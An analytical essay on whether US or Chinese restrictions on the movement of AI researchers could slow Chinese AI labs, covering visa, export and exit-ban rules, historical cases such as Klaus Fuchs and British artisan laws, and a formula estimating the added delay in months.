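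The last row uses a much broader definition of an AI researcher. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, whereas the research-data company Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网. The 60,000 comes from applying the share of US-based NeurIPS 2019 authors with Chinese first degrees, 27%, to Stanford's total. That share is probably too high for a group that includes so many ordinary developers.

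A control on departures would therefore have to stop about 60 leading researchers a year, or possibly as many as 200 if the recent rise is as steep as it looks. About 10,000 Chinese-educated authors of NeurIPS 2025 papers already work in China. Because the government can't tell in advance who will leave, it would have to restrict all 3,600 to stop the 60, or nearly 60 people for each departure prevented.

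Many of the 60 would be academics whose work is already public. About half of the researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed now work for companies. If the same is true of those who leave, about 30 a year would come from companies, close to the number that headhunters moved. Even fewer would come from frontier labs. But conference data cover those labs poorly because the labs keep much of their best work secret, and an engineer who has spent three years on unpublished training methods may not appear in the data.

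The number of people who matter most may be even smaller. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, it named 11 researchers, seven of them born in China, according to The Star. If a group of that size holds most of the valuable know-how at each lab, a control that stopped 58 of the 60 could still fail because of the two it missed.

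## Which controls exist, and whom can they stop?

Most of the 60 or so leading researchers who leave the United States for China each year can probably do so without breaking an American rule. American controls mainly restrict who may enter the country and who may see certain technology once there. China has gone much further in controlling who may leave, and it applies many of its restrictions without publishing them.

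### American rules on entry

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers from entering the United States if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. It has no end date, and neither President Biden nor Trump in his second term has withdrawn it. Undergraduates and green-card holders are exempt. The proclamation covers only student and exchange visas, so someone it keeps out as a student can still apply for a work visa later.

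The government has never published its list of institutions. Most of the people refused have been graduates of universities with close ties to the military, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Tsinghua is not in that group, so its graduate Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, could probably still have gone to Carnegie Mellon if the proclamation had been in force at the time.

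Visa revocations could reach more people. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. Trump undercut the policy within months by saying the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The Secretary of State may revoke a visa at his discretion, and courts seldom review the decision. Judges did intervene in spring 2025, when immigration officials cancelled the records that allow foreign students to stay in the country, and the government restored thousands of those records.

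Revoking a visa is a flawed way to protect know-how because it may just send home someone who has already acquired it. A student who loses a visa after four years in an American laboratory, for example, leaves with four years of learning. Officials can keep knowledge from a newcomer by refusing the visa in the first place.

In September 2025, Trump required employers to pay $100,000 with certain new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, in a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). Twenty states sued, arguing in part that only Congress can tax, and a federal judge struck the payment down in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). An appeals court then refused to let the officials collect the money during the government's appeal, as CUPA-HR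 (2026), an association of university personnel officers, reported in July. Another judge found the fee lawful, and a different appeals court is considering that case, according to the employment law firm Littler.

The administration renewed the blocked H-1B fee in September, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026). *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security also proposed a $103,265 fee through the ordinary rule-making process, with comments due by 24 September.

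Even if the courts upheld the original fee, it would not cover many of the relevant researchers. It applies mainly to workers who are outside the United States and have no valid H-1B visa, according to official guidance collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An employer would normally not owe the fee for a Chinese student who finishes a doctorate at Stanford and moves to a work visa without leaving the country. The fee also applies to workers of every nationality, and a frontier lab that pays a researcher millions can afford it more easily than a university can.

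### American rules on knowledge and work

The deemed-export rule controls what foreigners may learn inside the United States. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, and the employer may need a licence. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, points out that an oral briefing or a demonstration is enough to count as an export. The rule goes by the listener's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

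The deemed-export rule does not cover American citizens, green-card holders or protected groups such as refugees. It therefore doesn't apply to many senior Chinese-born researchers, who have had years to get a green card. It also exempts published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results the scientists intend and are free to publish. A university laboratory can therefore usually teach a Chinese doctoral student everything it does.

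A frontier lab's secret training methods don't qualify for either exemption, but the rule covers only technology on the control list, and most methods for training AI models aren't on it. So a lab can generally explain its learning-rate schedule to a Chinese employee without a licence. The June 2026 licence rule was an exception because it brought two Anthropic models under control.

The nearest American model for a ban on working for a rival comes from the chip industry. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required "US persons" to get a licence before helping factories in China to develop or make advanced chips. Advanced chips meant logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, and memory chips past set thresholds. An American engineer needed a licence to take a job improving production at such a factory, even if they brought no American equipment or documents.

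A similar rule for AI labs would miss most of the people it was meant to stop. A US person is a citizen, a green-card holder, a protected person such as a refugee, an American company, or anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese citizen working in San Francisco on a visa would therefore stop being a US person after moving to Beijing, and a green-card holder can give up the card. The rule would bind an American citizen who wanted to join DeepSeek, but few of the researchers who move to Chinese labs are likely to be American citizens.

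It would also need a firmer legal basis. The export-control statute lets the Commerce Department regulate US persons' activities connected to weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services, and the department justified the 2022 rule by linking advanced chips to such weapons. Officials would have to make the same argument about a chatbot company or ask Congress for a new power. Blocking sanctions on one Chinese lab would have a similar effect, since Americans may not provide services to a blocked company, but they too would leave Chinese citizens in China free to work at the lab.

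### Why a researcher can resign and fly home

California law voids non-compete agreements, which bar a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. Since 2024 this has applied even to agreements signed in another state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so they cannot use these agreements to stop engineers there from joining a competitor. English courts enforce non-competes if they are no wider than the employer needs, and Google DeepMind has used clauses of up to a year for some staff in London.

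Trade-secret law punishes people who take files, as it did Linwei Ding, and a judge can order a former employee not to use a particular secret. But under the federal statute, such an order may not prevent someone from taking a job. Any conditions on the new job must rest on evidence that the person is likely to misuse secrets, and "not merely on the information the person knows". Engineers can therefore use most of their tacit knowledge, such as how to rescue a failing training run, at any employer.

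The government has little power over departures either. Hamamoto's comparison of American, Japanese and Chinese rules lists no American provision that stops a person with valuable technology from leaving the country. It leaves out Cold War regulations that still let officials hold back a foreigner whose scientific knowledge an enemy, or a potential enemy, could put to military use. Officials would have to make that case for each person, and the foreigner could demand a hearing. For American citizens, the Supreme Court treats travel abroad as part of the liberty the Constitution protects. The State Department can revoke a passport on national-security grounds, but it needs a reason more specific than the holder's profession.

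Two bills from 2025 would go further. The Stop CCP VISAS Act, which Representative Riley Moore introduced, would end student visas for all Chinese citizens. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would stop Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. Neither has become law, and both lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Moore's bill would certainly have stopped Yang. Hawley's bill, like the chip rule, would not cover a Chinese citizen who has gone home, because that person is no longer a US person.

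### Vetting and secrecy inside labs

Because the law does little to restrict departures, American labs have to rely on deciding whom to hire and what to tell them. A lab can check a recruit's history, watch for unusual downloads and divide its secrets among teams. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, only staff it had briefed on the project could discuss it in shared offices. An engineer outside that group who left for a rival could have passed on rumours about o1 but not the method behind it.

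Secrecy of this kind applies to everyone, regardless of their nationality or where they go next. That includes an American who joins another American lab, from which the secret may spread further. The weakness of this secrecy is that the people who most need to know a method could also do the most with it elsewhere. For example, a lab can't keep the design of a training run from the engineers who run it.

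Labs also face legal limits on sorting people by nationality. They may, and sometimes must, keep controlled technology from a Chinese citizen on a work visa, but they generally may not refuse to hire an American for being born in China. Khawam and Schnabel propose vetting people by risk, which fits these limits better than a blanket rule would but depends on identifying the few who will leave.

### China's controls on leaving

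China began by advising AI executives in March 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States, because officials feared data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that officials also worried an executive might be detained as a bargaining chip. Around the same time, DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports.

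By May 2026, people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had to get official approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web reports that some people describe the passport arrangement as company policy and others as government guidance. It calls the result an informal exit ban that no court reviews.

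In September officials extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). It isn't clear whether the requirement covers the family of everyone on the list. Officials plan to add more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Restricting relatives' travel matters because a researcher on an approved trip is much more likely to come back if the family is still at home.

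The published law is narrower than this practice. State Council Order No. 841 took effect on 15 September 2026, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if two conditions hold:

- The person has violated rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters.
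- The violation "may endanger national industrial security or technological security".

The exit ban for technology in Article 4 has no stated time limit, while the article's other exit bans last from six months to three years. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they need not notify the person if doing so might affect national security. Hamamoto suggests that someone could therefore first learn of a ban at the airport.

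Article 4 names no industry, although Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that the restrictions specifically target people in batteries, rare earths and AI. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) read the article as requiring an actual violation, so that officials may not stop someone from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. But the approval system for Alibaba and DeepSeek staff restricts people on roughly that basis, which suggests that it rests on other powers or on pressure from officials.

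The condition may be easy to meet. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access or even conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad, and to review cases where an employee plans to join a foreign competitor. If officials decided that explaining a training method to a new American employer broke the export rules, Article 4 could cover a large part of the industry. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders won't know how China applies the rules until there are cases, according to The New Indian Express. Hamamoto had found no reported case by 6 November.

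Separate rules cover companies that send know-how abroad. Reed Smith (2026) describes China's Order No. 837, in force since 1 July, as a framework for supervising outbound investment from start to finish. Where China prohibits the export of a technology, the order also restricts sending technical staff abroad, arranging training abroad and advising foreigners across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

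Two Chinese nationals founded Manus in Beijing and then moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to get round American limits on investment, Prior writes. Meta agreed to buy the company for $2 billion in December 2025. Beijing blocked the deal and barred the two founders from leaving China. Incorporation in Singapore did not protect them, because an exit ban applies to people who are in China, wherever their company is registered. The ban could not have stopped a founder who had stayed in Singapore. The Next Web reports that several Chinese start-ups, including Moonshot, have since considered moving their legal home back to the mainland.

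### What China keeps and what it misses

Travel curbs both help and hurt Chinese labs. Suppose 100 of their researchers would have gone abroad in a given year, 20 for good and 80 for a year or two at a foreign company or university. If officials stop all 100, the labs keep 20 people they would have lost, but they miss out on what the other 80 would have learned and brought home. China probably gains if the 20 include the head of pretraining, but probably doesn't if they are ordinary engineers and the 80 would have worked at OpenAI.

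The present curbs are much better suited to keeping people than this example suggests. They fall on founders, executives and leading researchers, who are more likely to receive an American job offer than to take a junior post abroad to learn. Students, who do most of the long-term learning abroad, are still free to go. InternetUA also reports that much of China's AI elite developed after ChatGPT appeared, mostly inside Chinese companies. They have shown they can do good work without years abroad. The curbs mainly deprive them of conferences, short visits and informal conversations with foreign colleagues.

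The larger risk to China is that fewer people will come home. A researcher in California who hears that colleagues in Beijing need permission for a family holiday has one more reason to stay. If such curbs had deterred only the two founders among Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees, Moonshot might not exist. Some engineers may also turn down work abroad. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects an indefinite exit ban to have that effect, according to Prior.

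The United States' loss from an exit ban is less obvious, because the ban doesn't stop Chinese labs from publishing their methods and weights. If Beijing mainly wanted to keep methods from American labs, it would do better to restrict papers and open weights.

The restrictions can still keep rivals from learning what the papers leave out: failed ideas, plans for the next model, and techniques for training on Chinese chips. Those techniques are of little use to a company with plenty of Nvidia hardware, and a recruit's knowledge of failed ideas is less useful to a lab with plenty of compute.

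The United States stands to lose mostly the researchers themselves. For example, most of the researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab were born in China. If a curb had kept them there as students, Meta would have missed years of their work, however much Chinese labs published in the meantime. But the present curbs apply to people who are already well known in China, and most Chinese-born researchers at American labs arrived long before that stage. The curbs also keep American companies from getting whole teams, as Meta found with Manus.

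### Ways round the controls

| Control | Whom it can stop | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers with military-linked backgrounds | Study in a third country, or come later on a work visa |
| H-1B fee (original version blocked in court) | Mainly workers recruited from abroad | Hire foreign graduates already in the country, or employ the worker overseas |
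| Deemed-export rule | Foreigners in the United States without a green card, for controlled technology only | Get a green card or another country's citizenship |
| US-person rule (chips only) | Citizens, green-card holders and anyone on American soil | Leave the country, for a foreigner; give up the green card |
| Chinese travel approvals | Leading AI staff at Chinese firms and some of their relatives | Leave before becoming important, or advise from home |
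| Order No. 841 | Chinese citizens who have broken technology-export rules | Leave before officials act |

Third countries weaken almost every control. A student whom the United States turns away can do a doctorate in Toronto, Zurich or Singapore, read the same papers and meet many of the same people at conferences. The student does miss the chance to work at a lab in San Francisco, which matters if the most valuable knowledge is unpublished. Departures are just as hard to police. A researcher who leaves Google for a university in Singapore has not joined a rival, and American officials have no say if that researcher moves to Shanghai a year later.

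A company with an overseas office can hire people there without their crossing a border. ByteDance's Seed team recruits in the United States and Singapore as well as in China, so a Google engineer in California could join a Chinese lab without moving. Visa and exit rules wouldn't stop that move. A ban on such work modelled on the 2022 chip rule would work much better, because it would cover everyone on American soil, including Chinese citizens. American firms can also use overseas offices, employing researchers who can't get American visas in London or Vancouver.

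Remote advice is harder still to stop. An engineer can explain in a 20-minute call why a training run keeps failing. A call from California to Beijing about controlled technology is an export under American law, but most training know-how isn't controlled and a call leaves little evidence. China has tried to restrict such advice with the limits on cross-border technical guidance in Order No. 837. They apply to prohibited exports, though, and enforcing them would require knowing what people talk about. Calls do convey less than working alongside a colleague. The laser builders Collins studied often needed visits as well as telephone calls, and an adviser still working for the other side has limited time and a job to lose.

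The Next Web expects China's approval system to become harder to enforce as it expands from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand people. Firms can hold employees' passports, but officials must still decide who may attend a conference abroad and whether someone requesting a holiday is going to a job interview.

The Chinese curbs are least able to stop people who leave early in their careers. InternetUA reports Bloomberg's view that the curbs may force people with international ambitions to choose between staying in China and going abroad at the start of their careers. Those who leave then take few current secrets with them, but China loses the work of their whole careers. A 22-year-old Tsinghua graduate who has never worked at DeepSeek is not on any list of restricted people, and may have spent ten years in California by the time the authorities would want to add them.

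## What did earlier restrictions on skilled people achieve?

Britain spent more than a century trying to stop skilled workers from taking their trades abroad, and it ran into many of the difficulties that weaken today's controls. Other cases also help show how long a country can keep know-how from a rival: the Soviet atomic bomb, the split between scientists in warring countries after 1914, recent tension between the United States and China, and the spread of secrets among American companies. In most of these cases, something besides people's movement also changed, so they are only a rough guide to how a mobility control would affect AI.

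### Britain's artisans

An Act of 1718 made it a crime to recruit British artisans for work abroad. An artisan already overseas who ignored an official warning to come home could lose property and nationality. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a history based on government records, shows how Parliament widened the rules as new trades became valuable. Later Acts covered textiles, metalworking, and the equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. An Act of 1799 covered the recruitment of coal miners.

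The rules were hard to enforce. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote home in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England without taking a false oath. He answered with a line from Samuel Butler, "He that imposes an oath makes it". *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's summary of Jeremy's article, describes smugglers who loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. British officials abroad seldom identified offenders, apart from one energetic consul in Philadelphia. France kept recruiting key British workers despite the law, according to the publisher's description of *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the two countries' rivalry.

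Jeremy concludes that the policy became harder to enforce and more contradictory over time. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843, so for 19 years a mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine that he might not have been allowed to export.

The spread of cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States from 1790 to 1830 depended heavily on migrant artisans, as Jeremy found in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*. The best-known was Samuel Slater, who apprenticed in an early English cotton mill and sailed for the United States in 1789. A merchant firm in Rhode Island already owned spinning machines but couldn't get useful work out of them. Slater built better ones from memory, and by the end of 1790 the firm had a working water-powered mill.

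Richard Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in England in 1771, so the Americans were about 19 years behind. The War of Independence, a shortage of capital and cheap British cloth all contributed to this delay, and the ban may have too. Every country that wanted British artisans faced the same ban, so no comparison would show how many of the 19 years it caused.

Cotton spinning was a much better target for a mobility control than AI is now. The Rhode Island firm had few useful written descriptions to work from and no mechanic who had run such a mill, whereas Chinese labs have thousands of engineers who already train large models. The British ban still failed as soon as one suitable person got through.

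Artisans also became less important while the ban was in force. The blogger describes how know-how moved from individuals to small teams and then into machine tools, while British policy was slow to give more weight to blueprints and hardware. Something similar could happen in AI if labs write more of their know-how into software. The ability to copy files would then matter more, and where the engineers live would matter less.

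### What Klaus Fuchs was worth

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, was unusually well placed to help a rival. He belonged to the British team on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1944 he worked in New York on a method of separating the type of uranium a bomb needs. From that August until June 1946 he was at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to the US Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Los Alamos withheld nothing from him. In June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

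The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Most estimates of the time it saved through spying are between one and three years:

- The Joint Committee thought that Fuchs and three others had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.
- The historian David Holloway's research suggests that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). That would have been 16 to 40 months later.
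- Georgii Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet programme, put the saving at one or two years at most, in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).
- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate for Fuchs alone of six months to two years.

All these figures are informed guesses. Soviet physicists had reason to understate the help they received, and former intelligence officers had reason to exaggerate it. The Joint Committee's total includes Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union a year after the first test. The committee only suspected him of passing on secrets earlier. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), replying to a reader of *Why spy?*, says the saving is hard to quantify because the Soviets redid all the work themselves.

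The spies' information did not save more time partly because Soviet scientists had to check it. They couldn't be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, and Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the project, suspected that the Americans were feeding him false reports to make him waste money. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, could not tell most colleagues that he had spies' reports, so he passed on their contents by suggesting promising lines of research in seminars.

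The larger reason is that most of the work lay in producing uranium and plutonium, and Fuchs's description of the bomb could not speed up the mining of uranium or the building of a reactor. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the shortage of uranium and the damaged state of Soviet industry did more to slow the programme than the physics did. Stalin gave the bomb top priority only after Hiroshima, though his spies had been reporting on it since 1941. An experimental reactor began working in December 1946 and a reactor to produce plutonium in June 1948, according to the physicist Rudolf Peierls's review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

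The Soviet crash programme to build an atomic bomb took four years. If it would have taken five or six without the spies, they saved between a fifth and a third of the time. AI also requires both know-how and physical inputs, with chips in the place of uranium. The same share of a nine-month effort to match a rival's model would be two or three months.

I would be hard to find an AI recruit with the same breadth of knowledge, but a recruit has one advantage over Fuchs.

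A researcher who moves to a new lab can sit beside its engineers and answer their questions, while Klaus Fuchs could only send papers and talk to couriers. His case also shows the limits of a ban on movement, because he gave the Soviet Union his most valuable material while still working on the Allied bomb program.

Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb was much less useful. He left Los Alamos almost five years before the Americans found a workable design in spring 1951, so he mostly passed on their early ideas. The American physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that every important point of that early programme had turned out to be wrong. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet scientists still worked on one of the programme's designs until early 1954, without success. Fuchs had also told them about radiation implosion, which became central to the successful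 American design, but they did not see its significance at the time. They tested a first hydrogen bomb of their own design in August 1953. An AI researcher who changes labs too early could similarly harm the new lab by recommending a direction that the old lab later abandons.

### The scientific boycott after 1914

The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side far more thoroughly than a visa rule could. The Allies included Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers included Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

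*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how much the First World War interrupted scientific exchange, partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Organisers then barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half of them as late as 1925.

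The share of scientists' citations going to recent research from the enemy camp soon fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from home. Citations of the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the newer papers and were not just refusing to cite them.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists whose fields had relied on top research from the enemy camp with scientists whose fields had relied on top research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied on foreign work much more than American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The result held after the researchers accounted for differences between countries and fields, and they found no sign that the scientists who relied on foreign work had died in greater numbers.

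If progress is proportional to the number of papers, a 30% fall in output would make a year's work take about 17 months (12 / 0.7). That assumption is crude, but the affected scientists also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost five to 15 times as much output as the other half.

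Little of this loss can have come from stopping scientists changing jobs, because only about 1% of those in the two camps had moved from one to the other between 1900 and 1914. The war and the boycott mainly cut scientists off from the other camp's journals and meetings. A closer parallel in AI is American labs' decision to stop publishing their main methods, which keeps know-how from Chinese labs whether or not any researcher moves.

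### Tension between the United States and China since 2016

The years after 2016 are closer to the present case, because movement between the two countries became harder while most papers stayed open. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, studied what happened with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that an event affects with the change in a group that it should not affect:

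effect = (C_after − C_before) − (O_after − O_before).

C is the share of ethnically Chinese doctoral students who enrol in the United States, and O is the share among other students. If American universities became less attractive to all students, both shares would fall, and subtracting one from the other would cancel the shared decline. The method assumes that the two shares would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they did before 2016.

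Flynn and colleagues used online CVs of about 129,000 people who began science and engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019 and inferred their ethnicity from their names. A second set of about 51,000 CVs showed where graduates of American universities took their first jobs.

| Outcome for ethnically Chinese students or graduates | Change in percentage points | Change relative to the sample average |
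|---|---|---|
| Enrols in an American doctoral programme | −3.5 | −15% |
| The same, for students from top-ranked universities | −5.7 | −21% |
| Enrols in another English-speaking country | +2.2 | +13% |
| First job after an American degree is in the United States | −3.6 | −4% |
| First job after an American degree is in another English-speaking country | +0.85 | +33% |

By a rough calculation, about 5,760 fewer Chinese students started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 than otherwise would have. Increased enrolment in other English-speaking countries matches most of this fall, and Flynn and colleagues found no increase in the share of students who enrolled in China. Most of them therefore still received advanced training abroad.

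The drop in graduates staying in the United States may even have helped China. Graduates who went to other English-speaking countries account for less than a quarter of the drop. The rest took jobs elsewhere, and some presumably went home with an American education.

Chinese scientists also began citing American research less, especially recent and highly cited work. Yet those who had relied on it showed little or no decline in output. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. On these measures, the tension slowed research in the United States but hardly affected research in China, which is the opposite of what a mobility control is meant to do.

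The finding about Chinese output is weaker than it looks. Flynn and colleagues compared researchers in China who had mainly cited American work with those who had mainly cited British work. If the tension had hurt both groups equally, this comparison would not show the harm. A fall in citations of American papers is also ambiguous, because Chinese scientists could still read those papers and may have cited more of the growing body of Chinese work instead.

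These findings also don't isolate the effect of any particular ban. The changes began before most of the formal restrictions, and they affected ethnically Chinese people from third countries and probable Chinese Americans. Flynn and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to a sense of hostility. The data end in 2019, before Proclamation 10043 barred some Chinese graduate students, and they cover only scientists who publish, so they miss most of what happens inside a frontier lab.

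### Non-competes and the spread of company secrets

In 1985 Michigan legislators repealed the state's long-standing ban on enforcing non-compete agreements as part of a wider antitrust reform, apparently by accident. The repeal allowed employers to restrict job moves, and it is useful to researchers because it was not a response to anything that inventors or their employers were doing at the time.

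*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors in Michigan with inventors elsewhere, before and after the change, and allowed for developments in the car industry. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers, especially those with firm-specific skills and those who specialised in a narrow technical field.

A specialist in a narrow field has few potential employers other than competitors, so a non-compete leaves them little choice but to stay or take a different kind of work. This would also apply to an engineer who knows only how to pretrain very large models. An enforceable contract can therefore restrict the people whose knowledge a rival most wants, which the British emigration laws often failed to do.

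However, Marx and colleagues measured only how often people moved, and fewer moves do not necessarily slow rivals. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) finds that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch to another industry, where they earned less, probably because their old skills were less useful. Fewer workers moved into new types of jobs, a sign, according to the study, that the state became less dynamic technologically.

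Surveys from the same decade suggest that companies learn a good deal about their rivals without hiring from them. In a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly their secrets got out. Rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and usually knew in detail how the product or process worked within about a year of its development. Information about processes tended to leak more slowly than information about products. The firms said that information leaked through hiring, but also through patents, suppliers, customers, rivals taking products apart, and informal contact between engineers.

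A survey by Richard Levin and colleagues at Yale, published in 1987, asked about 650 research managers to rate ways of learning about a competitor's technology. On average, the managers rated doing their own research highest. Licensing and taking a rival's product apart also scored well. Hiring a rival's research staff scored lower, about the same as reading publications and going to technical meetings.

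These surveys record managers' opinions, and most of the firms were manufacturers. AI labs may depend more on hiring than those firms did, because training methods are processes that outsiders can't easily inspect. But AI know-how seems to spread faster than Mansfield's firms reported, since DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

### What makes a delay long or short

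The effect of a restriction seems to depend mostly on how many other ways scientists have to get the same knowledge. Scientists who lost journals, meetings and visits all at once after 1914 produced much less. Chinese scientists after 2016 kept access to papers and carried on almost as before. For many AI methods, recruiting someone who knows the method may be only weeks faster than the next-fastest way to learn it.

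Restricting people's movement delays a rival longer when the rival needs their hands-on skill, because its next-fastest way of learning may not teach that skill. The Rhode Island firm had the machines but needed Slater to make good ones, and people building a TEA laser needed contact with someone who had already built one. In AI, the same applies to skills such as rescuing a large training run, though Chinese labs can also develop these through practice.

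A rival's own expertise makes stolen or borrowed knowledge more useful to it, but also makes it better able to manage without that knowledge. Soviet physicists could use Fuchs's reports only because they already understood the subject, and the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb on its own within a few years. In 1789, by contrast, nobody in Rhode Island could have worked out Slater's methods quickly. After 1914 the best scientists lost the most, but they had lost nearly every source of foreign research at once. A mobility control removes only one source, and expert researchers are good at using the others.

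In all three respects, China's position in AI is much closer to the Soviet physicists' than to the Rhode Island mill owners'.

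## How many months could a control buy?

A short formula can turn the evidence so far into a delay in months. Nobody has measured its two most important inputs, the share of know-how that people bring and the share of moves that a control would stop, so its results are only illustrations. With the values that fit the evidence best, a control would set Chinese labs back by between two weeks and two and a half months. The delay could be much longer if papers are useless without someone who has already done the work.

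### A formula for the delay

Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and it allows three months for a new training run. If those three months are the implementation lag, the knowledge lag, K, is the remaining four.

An innovation can reach a Chinese lab through a researcher who moves there or by another route, including the lab's own experiments. Only the first arrival counts, because the lab needs the innovation only once. We assume that the routes work independently and at constant rates. A rate of 0.05 a month means roughly a 5% chance of delivering a given innovation in any month, however long the lab has already waited. The delay can then be calculated in four steps.

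1. The rates add up. If people deliver innovations at rate p and all the other routes together at rate q, the average wait is K = 1 / (p + q).
2. The people share, s, is the fraction of innovations that arrive first through a person who moved. It equals p / (p + q).
3. A control that stops a fraction e of the moves cuts the people rate from p to p(1 − e). This multiplies the total rate by (1 − es).
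4. The average wait rises to K / (1 − es). Subtracting the old wait gives

added delay = K / (1 − es) − K = K·es / (1 − es).

With K = 4, the total rate is 0.25 a month. If s is 0.2, people account for 0.05 of that and the other routes for 0.20. A control that stops half the moves lowers the total rate to 0.225, so the average wait becomes 1 / 0.225, or 4.4 months.

| People share (s) | Fraction of moves stopped (e) | Added delay | New gap | Average wait for know-how if nobody moved |
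|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 months | 7.4 months | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.3 months | 10.3 months | 8 months |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 10.3 months | 17.3 months | 20 months |

The delay grows much faster than the inputs do. In the last row, people are by far the quickest route, so the control leaves the lab relying on slow ones. That result also assumes the control stops 90% of moves. If it stopped 70%, the delay would halve, to about five months.

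### Which values are plausible

The knowledge lag of four months is a rough guess. It assumes Epoch AI's illustrative three months for a training run, but a lab short of chips may need longer to prepare and run one. If implementation took six of the seven months, K would be one month and every delay in the table would be a quarter as long. The gap may also be longer than seven months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a 12-month gap and the same three months for training, K would be nine months and the three delays would be 1.0, 7.4 and 23 months.

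No study gives a figure for s, the share due to researchers' moves, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much those moves contribute compared with the other routes. In the Yale survey of the 1980s, research managers rated hiring a rival's staff about as useful as reading publications, which would fit a low s.

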